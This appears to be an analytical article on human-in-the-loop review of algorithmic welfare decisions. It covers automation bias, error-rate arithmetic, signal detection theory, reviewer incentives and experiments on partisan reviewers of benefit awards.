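# Human review of algorithmic welfare decisions: when reviewers correct errors and when they add to them

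## How algorithms and human reviewers share welfare decisions

A welfare algorithm is a computer program that a public agency uses to help decide who gets support, how much they get, and whose claim needs a closer look. The support may be cash, food assistance, unemployment pay, health cover or hours of care at home. Some of these programs learn patterns from past cases, while other, much simpler ones apply fixed rules written by people. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to overseeing AI in US public benefits, treat both kinds as AI because they go wrong in similar ways: a programmer mistranslates a rule into code, the input data are inaccurate, or a case that needs judgement doesn't get it.

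Agencies that use algorithms in welfare decisions usually say that a human reviewer makes the final decision. The reviewer sees the algorithm's recommendation for a case, which may be a proposed decision or a risk score. Under human-in-the-loop review, a recommendation takes effect only if the reviewer accepts it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on recruiting, distinguishes this from two other arrangements. In one, a human "on the loop" watches the system run and steps in only when something needs attention. In the other, the system runs with no person in control. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight of programs that assess eligibility for essential benefits.

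### What the algorithms produce

Eligibility programs produce a yes, a no or an amount. One Dutch municipality gives its caseworkers a rule engine, a program that encodes the written law on benefits as explicit conditions. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), legal experts validate the coded rules, and caseworkers consult the engine while making their own determination. Other eligibility programs score the answers on an assessment form and convert the total into a benefit, such as a number of care hours.

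Fraud-detection programs compare records from different sources, check identity documents or search for unusual transactions, then produce a flag or a score. A flag is a reason to investigate a claim, but it doesn't prove fraud. Because fraud by recipients is rare, most flags can be wrong even when the program is accurate. Suppose that 100 claims in 10,000 are fraudulent, and that a program flags 90 of those 100 along with 5 per cent of the honest claims. Of the 585 claims flagged, 495 would be honest.

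When there isn't enough help for everyone, a program may rank people by need or risk. If an agency has 200 places, the person ranked 201st goes without, even though the list doesn't formally refuse anyone. Los Angeles County runs a system of this general kind to prevent homelessness. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, contrasts it with fraud detection by asking who bears the burden of a false alarm. In Los Angeles the state does, by helping someone who might have managed anyway, whereas in a badly run fraud system the burden falls on the wrongly accused claimant. The contrast is useful, but it leaves out people whom a prevention model misses, who bear the full burden of that mistake.

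Agencies have used language models in chatbots for the public, and the same technology can draft a reply or case summary for a caseworker to check and send. Checking a draft differs from checking a score. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, open-ended text often has no single correct answer to check it against. An eligibility recommendation usually does, at least in principle, because the law sets out the criteria.

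### Where the reviewer comes in

In the simplest arrangement, the algorithm makes a recommendation before the reviewer considers the case. The reviewer sees "refuse" on the screen and clicks to accept or reject it, with or without opening the file. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) identifies a weakness in this order, since it leaves the reviewer solely responsible for telling good advice from bad. It describes an alternative in which the reviewer and the program judge the case independently before their answers are compared.

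A reviewer may instead receive a score without a recommended decision. For example, a caseworker who has gathered the facts might see that a claimant scores 17 out of 20 for risk, and have to decide how much weight to give that score alongside a landlord's letter and a phone call. Disagreement with the algorithm is harder to define in this arrangement, unless the agency has set a threshold above which a score implies a particular decision.

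Fraud units mostly work differently. The program scans every claim and sends a small number to investigators, so strictly speaking, human-in-the-loop review covers only those cases. The remaining payments go out as usual. Investigators can clear an honest claimant whom the program flagged, but they cannot catch a false claim that it missed, because they never see the file.

Some designs divide authority by the type of decision. In *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for ranking people who need humanitarian aid, the program builds a queue for human review, and only a person can reject someone.

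### What each of them has to go on

The algorithm uses only the information in its database. It can weigh more of that information than a person can, in a fraction of the time, and it applies the same criteria to every case. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that such programs are particularly bad at determining whether someone "needs" a service or "intends" to deceive, and that the problem is worse for disabled people, whose circumstances the data often represent poorly.

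A reviewer can read a doctor's letter, call an employer, notice that two documents contradict each other, or ask the claimant what happened. A caseworker can also make an exception when a rule fits a case badly. Dedyaev, drawing on older research on frontline officials, notes that making an exception to a coded rule for one person requires redesigning the system. Allowing reviewers to override the program restores some of that flexibility, but it also lets their prejudices and moods affect decisions. Reviewers have more information than the program only if they gather it, and not if they just spend ninety seconds reading the same six fields the program used.

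### One claim from start to finish

Carol Dunne, an invented claimant, cleans offices and applies for an income supplement. To qualify, her earnings over the past three months must average less than $1,500 a month, and back pay for earlier periods does not count. She earned $1,300, $1,300 and $2,200. The last figure includes $900 that her employer owed her from the previous year, so under the rules her average is $1,300 and she qualifies.

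The wage database holds only the totals, which the algorithm averages to $1,600, so it recommends refusing Dunne's claim. Her payslip has a line marked "arrears", but it is in the file as a scanned image that the algorithm does not read. If the reviewer opens the scan and knows the rule on arrears, Dunne gets her money. If the reviewer accepts the recommendation, she is wrongfully denied, meaning she is refused support although she meets the criteria.

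The same wrong recommendation could have had other causes. The database might have attached another Carol Dunne's wages to her record, or a clerk might have typed an extra digit. A programmer might also have left the exemption for back pay out of the code. Everyone with back pay would then get the same wrong answer, and a different reviewer would have to spot it in each case.

If the $2,200 was instead ordinary overtime, her average really is $1,600 and the recommendation to refuse is correct. A reviewer who approves the claim anyway after hearing that she is behind on her rent creates a wrongful award, meaning support for someone who does not meet the criteria. A wrongful award can also start with the algorithm. For example, it recommends payment because her recorded wages are low, and the reviewer overlooks a bank statement in the file that shows a second job. A reviewer can also turn a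 sound recommendation to pay into a wrongful denial by deciding on a hunch that cleaners always have cash work on the side.

Wrongful denials come to light more often than wrongful awards. Dunne may appeal against a refusal if she understands the notice, but someone who receives money by mistake has no reason to appeal. An agency that measures its errors by counting complaints will therefore miss most wrongful awards, as well as the wrongful denials of people who gave up.

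### Following advice too much, too little or selectively

An override is any decision by a reviewer that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, whether good or bad. The reviewer who found the arrears and the one who was sorry about the rent both overrode the algorithm.

Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, discounting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the two as over-compliance and under-compliance, and both make decisions worse. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's stereotypes or prior views. A reviewer who thinks single men ought to find work may accept recommendations to refuse them with little scrutiny, but check more carefully when the algorithm recommends refusing a mother.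 That reviewer's overall rate of agreement with the algorithm might still be ordinary.

An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If reviewers override 3 per cent of recommendations, the algorithm may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking the cases. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

Officials may not usually defer to algorithmic tools. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials, who said they most often combined the tool with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. These self-reports are limited because officials who defer without noticing will not report it.

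### The cockpit and the control room

Concern that people are poor at checking good machines predates these benefit systems. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in industrial plants, with examples from flight decks. Engineers automate a process because they think the human operator is slow and unreliable, then ask the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. By then, the operator's skills have faded from lack of use, but handling the failure takes more skill than usual.

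Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer considers more factors than a person can and applies more exact criteria, no operator can check its working in real time, and Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the computer's decision looks acceptable. If engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how useful that check is.

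Only some of this applies to a benefits office. A claim file doesn't change while the caseworker reads it, and the right answer is set by law. The comparison holds better for the loss of skill and the long run of mostly correct outputs. Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about current AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on their own. They conclude that overseeing these agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them.

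Aviation psychologists named this problem automation bias in the 1990s. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people using automated cues as a substitute for looking for information themselves, which leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong alert or wrong advice. In Dunne's case, overlooking the second job because the program did not flag it would be an omission error, and refusing her because the screen showed "refuse" would be a commission error.

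Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a commission error by pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Nearly all of them shut down the engine after receiving a false engine-fire message, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available.

A finding that people miss things when using a computer is much more informative with an unaided comparison group, because people miss things without computers too. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, ran a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable, though not perfect, and the people who worked without it did better. A NASA study, *Automation*, also compared people with and without an aid on the same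 events. It traced the omission errors to the presence of the aid and ruled out general complacency. The aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly but hurt it when it was wrong, so its overall effect depends partly on how often each happens.

### Better than what?

A claim that human review "works" needs a comparison, and three are in use: the reviewed decision against the algorithm alone, against a person working without the algorithm, or against whichever of those two does better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call an improvement on the unaided person "augmentation" and an improvement on both "synergy". They illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same set-up, and an equally accurate algorithm, for different tasks.

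| Task | Algorithm alone | Person alone | Person with algorithm | Change from algorithm alone | Change from person alone | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 points | +9 points | +9 points |

On the hotel reviews, people scored 14 points higher with the algorithm than without it, but the algorithm did better alone than with people.

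The wider literature shows the same split. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an algorithm beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the algorithm. In a successor study of generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better performer. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the study's 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Results varied enormously between tasks in both studies, so these averages don't predict how well reviewers and algorithms would work together in a benefits office.

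The comparison is difficult to make outside the laboratory. A judge who keeps someone in jail before trial never learns whether that person would have offended if released, and an agency that investigates only flagged claims never learns how many of the others were false. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution, which is to show the algorithm's recommendation to the decision-maker in a random half of cases. The share of people who would have behaved well if released is unknown, but it is the same in both halves apart from chance. It therefore cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference between decisions made with and without the recommendation. For the algorithm alone, which decided no cases in the trial, the method gives only a range.

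Different comparisons can lead to opposite practical advice. Suppose an algorithm is right in 60 cases out of 100, a caseworker working alone is right in 80, and the two together are right in 75. The caseworker's review improves on the algorithm by 15 cases, but the agency would still do better to switch the algorithm off. Judging the algorithm therefore requires knowing how the caseworker performs without it. To judge the review, one holds the algorithm fixed and measures whether a reviewer who can overrule it corrects more errors than he or she adds.

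## When human review lowers errors and when it raises them

Whether review lowers the number of wrong decisions depends on three rates. The algorithm's error rate, e, is the share of its recommendations that are wrong. The correction rate, c, is the share of those that the reviewer corrects. The harmful override rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer turns into errors.

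If every decision is a yes or a no, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, and overriding a correct one always produces an error. Two kinds of error are left after review. The algorithm's errors that the reviewer let through make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the errors that the reviewer added make up (1 − e)f. The share of wrong decisions after review is therefore

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

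Without review it would simply be e. The reviewer has removed c·e and added (1 − e)·f, so review helps only if

c·e > (1 − e)·f

Put another way, more than half of the reviewer's overrides have to be right.

Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a reviewer corrects 50 of those errors. The reviewer also sees the 900 correct recommendations, and overturning 5 per cent of them adds 45 errors, so the total only falls from 100 to 95. If the reviewer overturns 8 per cent, that adds 72 errors and the total rises to 122. In this example, review increases total errors if the reviewer overturns more than 50 of the 900 correct recommendations, or about 5.6 per cent.

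But when most recommendations are wrong, even a reviewer who decides at random will usually lower errors. In the earlier fraud example, 495 of the 585 flagged claims were honest. If the program recommended stopping payment on every flagged claim, a reviewer who decided each one by coin toss would cut the wrong decisions among them from 495 to about 293.

### Better algorithms need more careful reviewers

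Rearranging the condition shows that review breaks even when the reviewer wrongly overrides a share c·e/(1 − e) of the algorithm's correct decisions, where e is the algorithm's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. This break-even rate falls quickly as the algorithm improves. If the reviewer catches half the errors, the rate is about 5.6 per cent when the algorithm is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, but only about 1 per cent when the algorithm is wrong in 2 per cent.

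| Errors before review, per 1,000 claims | Correction rate | Harmful override rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 100 | 50% | 8% | 50 | 72 | 122 |
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| 20 | 50% | 1% | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in the first and third rows, but reduces errors slightly with the weaker algorithm and nearly triples them with the better one.

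The table probably overstates the benefit of human review, because it keeps the correction rate at 50 per cent as the algorithm improves. The errors that remain may be harder to catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026) found that stricter settings left fewer false matches, but that reviewers had more trouble spotting those that remained. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, a "prevalence effect" that *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) observed in people labelling images.

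Paying reviewers for accuracy gives them less reason to check carefully as the algorithm improves. If an agency pays a $1 bonus for every correct final decision and the algorithm is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a reviewer who catches every error earns on average 10 cents more per case than one who accepts everything unread. If the algorithm is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the difference is 2 cents, and the agency would have to raise the bonus to $5 to restore it. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this for reviewers who care only about average pay and effort. If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows at least in inverse proportion to the algorithm's error rate. Other formulas may slow this growth, but no rule based only on accuracy stops it. They propose that employers plant some wrong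 recommendations whose right answers they know, and pay a bonus for catching them. The reward for care then depends on how many errors the employer plants, even if the algorithm rarely makes its own.

Yin and colleagues build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, that an organisation may even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had reached a similar result in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, where an employer who wants effort from its staff invests less in the machine's reliability. Caseworkers are usually salaried, so these results don't carry over exactly. But a supervisor who judges caseworkers by their results has the same difficulty getting effort from them, since a caseworker who accepts everything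 from an algorithm with a 2 per cent error rate will be right 98 per cent of the time.

Yin and colleagues also assume that reviewers never spoil a correct recommendation, so f is zero and review can't raise the number of errors. If a reviewer accepts every recommendation, c and f are both zero and the total stays at e. Automation bias can therefore make review useless, but it can't on its own make reviewed decisions worse than the algorithm's, though it can make them worse than the same person's unaided decisions. Review does worse than the algorithm alone only when the reviewer's overrides are wrong more often than right.

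### The same total, different people harmed

The formula adds up errors regardless of who suffers them. In a hypothetical example, the algorithm treats 500 local claimants and 500 immigrant claimants identically. For each group, it recommends 225 correct awards, 225 correct denials, 25 wrongful denials and 25 wrongful awards.

The reviewer is more sympathetic to locals. Among them, the reviewer fixes 60 per cent of the wrongful denials, leaving 10, but overturns 2 per cent of the correct awards, which adds an average of 4.5 wrongful denials per batch. Wrongful denials of locals therefore fall from 25 to 14.5. The reviewer is less willing to take money away from locals, and fixes only 20 per cent of the wrongful awards, leaving 20. Overturning 8 per cent of the correct denials adds another 18.

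For immigrants, the rates are reversed. Reviewers fix 20 per cent of wrongful denials and 60 per cent of wrongful awards, and they overturn 8 per cent of correct awards and 2 per cent of correct denials.

| | Wrongful denials before review | Wrongful denials after | Wrongful awards before review | Wrongful awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locals | 25 | 14.5 | 25 | 38 |
| Immigrants | 25 | 38 | 25 | 14.5 |
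| Both groups | 50 | 52.5 | 50 | 52.5 |

Total errors rise from 100 to 105, which an agency could easily mistake for random variation. But eligible immigrants are now more than two and a half times as likely as eligible locals to be turned away, whereas under the algorithm the two groups were equally likely to be turned away.

The usual checks would not show that this reviewer favours locals, because the reviewer overrides 8.5 per cent of recommendations in each group and ends up with 52.5 errors in each. An auditor would have to look at whether the overrides grant or deny claims, or at the share of claims paid, which has gone from 50 per cent in both groups to 54.7 per cent for locals and 45.3 per cent for immigrants. A reviewer who favoured immigrants to the same degree would produce the same figures with the groups reversed.

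### Sensitivity and threshold

Two reviewers can have different values of c and f because one is worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or because they are equally good at that but one acts on less evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements from uncertain evidence, separates these two causes. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and the threshold is how much evidence the reviewer wants before acting.

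The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with two people in a memory test, who have to say which faces they have seen before. One recognises 84 per cent of the faces they have seen and wrongly claims to recognise 16 per cent of the new ones. The other recognises 98 per cent and wrongly claims to recognise 50 per cent. The first has more answers right overall, 84 per cent against 74, but on the theory's assumptions their memories are equally good and the second is just more willing to say they have seen a face.

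*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee algorithms, treating an error in the algorithm's output as the signal to detect. The correction rate is the share of errors that the reviewer acts on, and the harmful override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides.

The standard version of the theory assumes that the evidence in each kind of case follows a bell curve, and measures sensitivity as the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The reviewer who raised errors from 100 to 122, with a correction rate of 50 per cent and a harmful override rate of 8 per cent, has a sensitivity of about 1.4. If the same reviewer, with no gain in sensitivity, demanded much stronger evidence and so overturned only 1 per cent of correct recommendations, the correction rate would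 drop to about 18 per cent. Total errors would still fall to 91, with 82 missed and 9 new. With the better algorithm, which makes only 20 errors, even this cautious reviewer would raise the total to about 26, so the right threshold depends on how often the algorithm is wrong.

A reviewer acting in good faith can add errors by overriding the algorithm on evidence that seems strong. Suppose an oddity in the file, such as a payslip that doesn't match the form, appears with half of the wrong recommendations and 8 per cent of the correct ones. It feels like strong evidence because it is about six times as common when the algorithm has erred. But if there are 100 wrong recommendations and 900 correct ones, it will appear with 50 of the wrong ones and 72 of the correct ones. A reviewer who overrides every time it appears will be wrong more often than right.

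Effort and information should mainly affect sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can tell a wrong refusal from a correct one. Opening the scanned payslip helps with this, as does knowing the rule on arrears. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that people must detect the relevant cues to monitor successfully, and that problems with attention, motivation or training can prevent this. Information about the algorithm's track record is an exception because it should affect the reviewer's threshold for overriding the algorithm.

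Political preference should mainly change the threshold for overriding a recommendation, raising it for some recommendations and lowering it for others. The sympathetic reviewer in the example needs little evidence to override a refusal of a local and a lot to override an award to one. Preference can also affect sensitivity if the reviewer reads only the files where the recommendation is unwelcome. The invented rates include some of this effect, since they imply a sensitivity of about 1.7 for refusals of locals and 1.2 for awards to them, along with the larger difference in threshold.

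Training and better files might help a reviewer with poor sensitivity, but there is no obvious reason why they would change the threshold of someone who thinks immigrants get too much welfare. A shifted threshold won't always show up in accuracy scores. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that recommendations shifted people's thresholds without significantly changing their overall accuracy.

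### When the recommendation changes what the reviewer minds getting wrong

An algorithm's recommendation gives the reviewer information, which they may or may not believe. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model how it also changes how much the decision-maker minds each kind of mistake. A judge whose decision to release someone turns out to be wrong is in more trouble if the algorithm advised against release than if it recommended it.

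The model has a safe action and a risky one. In a benefits office that worries about fraud, the safe action is to refuse a claim and the risky one is to pay it. Suppose a wrongful denial and a wrongful award each count as a loss of 1. A reviewer who wants to minimise the expected loss pays whenever the claimant is at least 50 per cent likely to qualify.

Now suppose the algorithm recommends refusal, and a wrongful award made against its advice feels three times as bad to the reviewer as a wrongful refusal. After weighing all the evidence, including the recommendation, the reviewer thinks a claimant is 70 per cent likely to qualify. The expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from refusing and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from paying, so the reviewer refuses despite believing the claimant probably qualifies. The reviewer will now pay against a recommendation to refuse only if he or she thinks the claimant is at least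 75 per cent likely to qualify.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why people might behave like this. The first is institutional. A bad outcome can trigger an audit or a lawsuit, and people can defend themselves by showing that they followed the standard advice. The second comes from prospect theory, which holds that people feel losses from a reference point more keenly than equal gains. Here the reference point is what would have happened if the reviewer had followed the recommendation.

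The extra penalty for a mistake made against the algorithm's advice may differ between the two kinds of mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess expect it to be smaller when a decision-maker plays safe against advice to take a risk, because such mistakes often go unseen. An employer, for example, never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. The difference is less clear in welfare, where appeals expose some wrongful denials and audits expose some wrongful awards. Much depends on which of these errors gets a caseworker into trouble.

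As reviewers' extra fear of contradicting the recommendation grows, they follow it more often, and in the extreme they depart from it only when they are certain. This wastes what they know about the case. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that giving a recommendation can then be worse than giving none, which could never happen if the reviewer interpreted it correctly and had no such fear. The damage is greatest in hard cases, where some chance of error is unavoidable.

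They compare the reviewer with an unaided person, but review looks better when compared with the algorithm alone. Because a reviewer of this kind overrides the algorithm only when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the extra penalty for doing so, the overrides improve decisions on average. The model therefore explains a low correction rate well, but it can't explain a reviewer who makes the algorithm's decisions worse. That requires another explanation, such as the reviewer misjudging the evidence or wanting a different outcome from the one the agency wants.

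McLaughlin and Spiess briefly raise the possibility that a reluctance to contradict the algorithm may improve decisions by the agency's standard when the reviewer already weighs errors differently from the agency. For example, if the reviewer who favours locals accepted every recommendation, the total would return to 100 errors and the two groups would again be treated equally. This is one argument for binding reviewers in advance.

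One proposed remedy is for the algorithm to withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. If it can return "no recommendation" without adding to the reviewer's burden, some recommendation policy exists that does at least as well as either the person or the algorithm alone. To find that policy, the agency needs to know something about where its caseworkers do better unaided. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024) approaches this problem by modelling what people would decide without a recommendation and whether they would follow one.

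### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a wrongful denial and a wrongful award as one error each, though a family wrongly refused rent money would probably consider the denial worse. In the example, review raised errors among locals from 50 to 52.5, but it also replaced many wrongful denials with wrongful awards. If a wrongful denial counts three times as much as a wrongful award, review lowers the weighted total for locals from 100 to 81.5 and raises it for immigrants from 100 to 128.5. For locals, review lowers the weighted total once a wrongful denial counts about a quarter more than a wrongful award. A reviewer who is quick to overturn refusals may therefore be acting on a defensible view of how much worse wrongful denials are, provided the reviewer applies that view to everyone.

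The formula also requires a right answer, and it is hard to say how many hours of home care somebody needs. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) deals with this problem in college admissions by testing only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. This can show how much influence the algorithm has without establishing whether it is right. Similarly, Langer and colleagues note that nobody can detect unfair outputs without first choosing a standard of fairness, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a system's supplier, the agency using it, lawmakers and judges may each hold a different one.

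The formula doesn't include time. If each of the 1,000 reviews takes ten minutes, the reviewer who lowered errors from 100 to 95 spent about 167 hours, or 33 hours for each error avoided, and every claimant waited longer. Unsuccessful reviews take time too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of review in the main US food-assistance programme, accounts for this time. When it assumed that staff corrected flagged errors less successfully, 24 jurisdictions instead of 27 reached the target for payment errors under a mix of flagged and ordinary review. A failed correction was especially harmful in that mix because a flagged case received no ordinary review afterwards.

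The share of an algorithm's errors that a reviewer corrects depends on both the reviewer's own accuracy and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. A caseworker who decides 80 per cent of claims correctly without help can be expected to catch 80 per cent of the algorithm's errors only if the two make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same wage database, they will tend to be wrong about the same people, and the caseworker might catch only 20 per cent. With an algorithm that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, review would then reduce errors overall only if the caseworker wrongly overturned fewer than 2.2 per cent of the algorithm's correct decisions, compared with 8.9 per cent if the mistakes were independent.

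Shared information can also mislead reviewers by leading them to count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses people who treat a machine's advice as independent of what they already know when it partly rests on the same evidence. A caseworker who reads $1,600 in the database and then sees the algorithm recommend refusal may think that two sources agree when there is only one. In the paper's model, advice helps if the person and the machine know mostly different things. With more overlap, advice from a weak algorithm makes people's decisions worse than they would be without it. When the overlap is high enough, it is always best for either the person or the algorithm to decide alone.

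## Experiments in which people approve or reject an algorithm's welfare awards

Researchers need cases with known right answers to measure how many errors reviewers correct and how many they add. Benefits offices rarely have many such cases, but experimenters can write them. Dores Cruz, Starke and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind for *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences*, a preprint about financial support for locals and immigrants.

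The participants acted as human-in-the-loop reviewers of recommendations from algorithms with and without a systematic bias. The experiments had 2,545, 1,605 and 1,648 participants. Each participant decided about 20 cases, for a total of nearly 116,000 decisions.

Two short abstracts summarise the results, one with the preprint and the other in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a meeting of European social psychologists. Neither includes the eligibility rule or the error rates of the algorithms or reviewers, so the abstracts show the direction of the main results but not their size.

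### Did the reviewers beat the algorithm?

According to both abstracts, reviewers on average did not reliably correct the algorithms' errors, and in some conditions they made matters worse. Dores Cruz and colleagues then tried paying reviewers for accuracy and clarifying the instructions. They report in the preprint's abstract that reviewers still had higher error rates than the algorithms after these changes, but in the conference abstract they say only that reviewers' error rates were "not lower".

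The two statements are compatible, because a higher rate is also not lower, but the conference wording also allows for equal rates. Only the underlying error rates could show whether the reviewers did worse or merely no better. Both abstracts support the conclusion that review brought no overall gain, even with help.

If the reviewers did do worse, the gap could still be small, because an experiment with 1,605 people can detect small differences. If participants were wrong in 20 per cent of cases, the experiment would measure their average error rate to within about one percentage point, even allowing for the tendency of one person's decisions to resemble each other. The researchers could then confidently report that reviewers did worse than an algorithm with an 18 per cent error rate, a difference of only two cases in a hundred.

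By the error formula, more than half of the reviewers' overrides were wrong if they raised the number of errors, and exactly half were wrong if they made as many errors as the algorithm would have alone.

Despite this result, the reviewers may still have had some ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. To match the accuracy of an algorithm that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a reviewer has to be nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. If the algorithm is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, the reviewer only has to be 2.3 times as likely. The same result could therefore come from reviewers who were fairly good at spotting the errors of an accurate algorithm or who could barely spot the errors of a poor one.

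People can add errors without being partisan, simply by trusting their own judgement too much. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment on delegating predictions to algorithms, in which participants made the final estimates less accurate when they could adjust the recommendations. Political preference may still explain which errors people add.

### What partisanship changed

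The preprint's abstract links reviewers' political preferences to the type of errors they made, and the conference abstract describes "distinct partisan biases" among Democrats and Republicans. Neither abstract specifies which errors were typical of each party.

Several patterns would fit this description. The most obvious is that Republicans wrongly refused more immigrants and Democrats wrongly paid more of them. But Republicans might have been stricter with everyone and Democrats more generous with everyone, in which case neither party was favouring one group over the other. Or one party might have treated locals and immigrants alike while the other did not. An agency would want to know which pattern it had, because it could correct general strictness by telling staff how much evidence to require, whereas favouritism towards one group is discrimination.

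Reviewers can also make different types of error without differing in how many they make, as with the invented reviewers who favoured locals or immigrants. In an office with equal numbers of each kind of reviewer, the overall share of claims paid might look normal, even though each claimant's chances depended on who opened the file.

Whether a reviewer's preference does harm depends partly on the algorithm. A hypothetical reviewer who looks for reasons to pay immigrants overturns 60 per cent of wrong refusals and 20 per cent of correct ones. The table applies these rates to 100 immigrants whom an algorithm recommends refusing, using invented error rates for a biased and an unbiased algorithm.

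| Algorithm | Wrong refusals before review | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against immigrants | 40 | 24 | 12 | 28 |
| Unbiased | 10 | 6 | 18 | 22 |

The reviewer behaves the same way in both rows, but reduces errors by 12 with the biased algorithm and increases them by 12 with the unbiased one. A reviewer with the opposite sympathies would approve most of the biased algorithm's wrong refusals.

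Dores Cruz and colleagues used both biased and unbiased algorithms. People often defend human review as a protection against biased programs, and the results with the biased algorithms are the ones relevant to that claim. The abstracts don't report them separately. An average that shows no gain could mean that reviewers corrected some of the biased algorithms' decisions but made some of the unbiased algorithms' decisions worse, or that they failed to improve either.

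### Paying for accuracy and clarifying instructions

The researchers tried two changes that address different causes of error. Clearer instructions should help people who misunderstood the task. A payment for accuracy should help people who understood it but didn't take enough care, or who preferred another outcome but were willing to give it up for money.

According to the preprint's abstract, both approaches reduced reviewers' error rates. The conference abstract describes the improvements as modest and mainly among Democrats. These accounts can both be true, since fewer errors among Democrats would lower the overall error rate. For example, if half of the reviewers were Democrats and their error rate fell by 4 percentage points while nobody else's changed, the overall rate would fall by 2 points.

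There are several possible reasons why Democrats improved more. They may have made more errors at first, which left more room to improve. They may have erred because they misunderstood the task, while Republicans erred out of conviction. Or the clearer instructions may have required something Democrats already favored, such as judging locals and immigrants by the same standard. Choosing among these explanations would require each party's rates of wrongful denials and wrongful awards before and after the change. Without those rates, we can't conclude that Republicans are generally harder to persuade.

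A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers became better at checking, either. When reviewers do worse than the algorithm, they can improve just by overriding it less. Suppose an algorithm gets 20 cases in 100 wrong, and reviewers correct 6 of those errors but add 12, for a total of 26. A bonus for accuracy could bring the total down to 23 in at least two ways:

- Reviewers check more carefully and correct 9 errors, while still adding 12.
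- Reviewers make half as many overrides, so they correct only 3 errors and add 6.

For an agency that wants reviewers to catch the algorithm's mistakes, the extra checking is welcome, but the drop in overrides is a concern even though the error rate is the same. The correction rate is needed, along with the total error rate, to tell whether an incentive improved review or only reduced it.

### How closely the task resembles casework

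The researchers could count errors, so each case must have had a right answer, presumably fixed by a rule. Having a fixed answer limits what a reviewer can contribute. A careful participant could have decided every case correctly if the screen showed everything needed to apply the rule, and the errors would then have come from inattention, confusion or unwillingness. If the screen left something out, even a careful participant would have had to guess.

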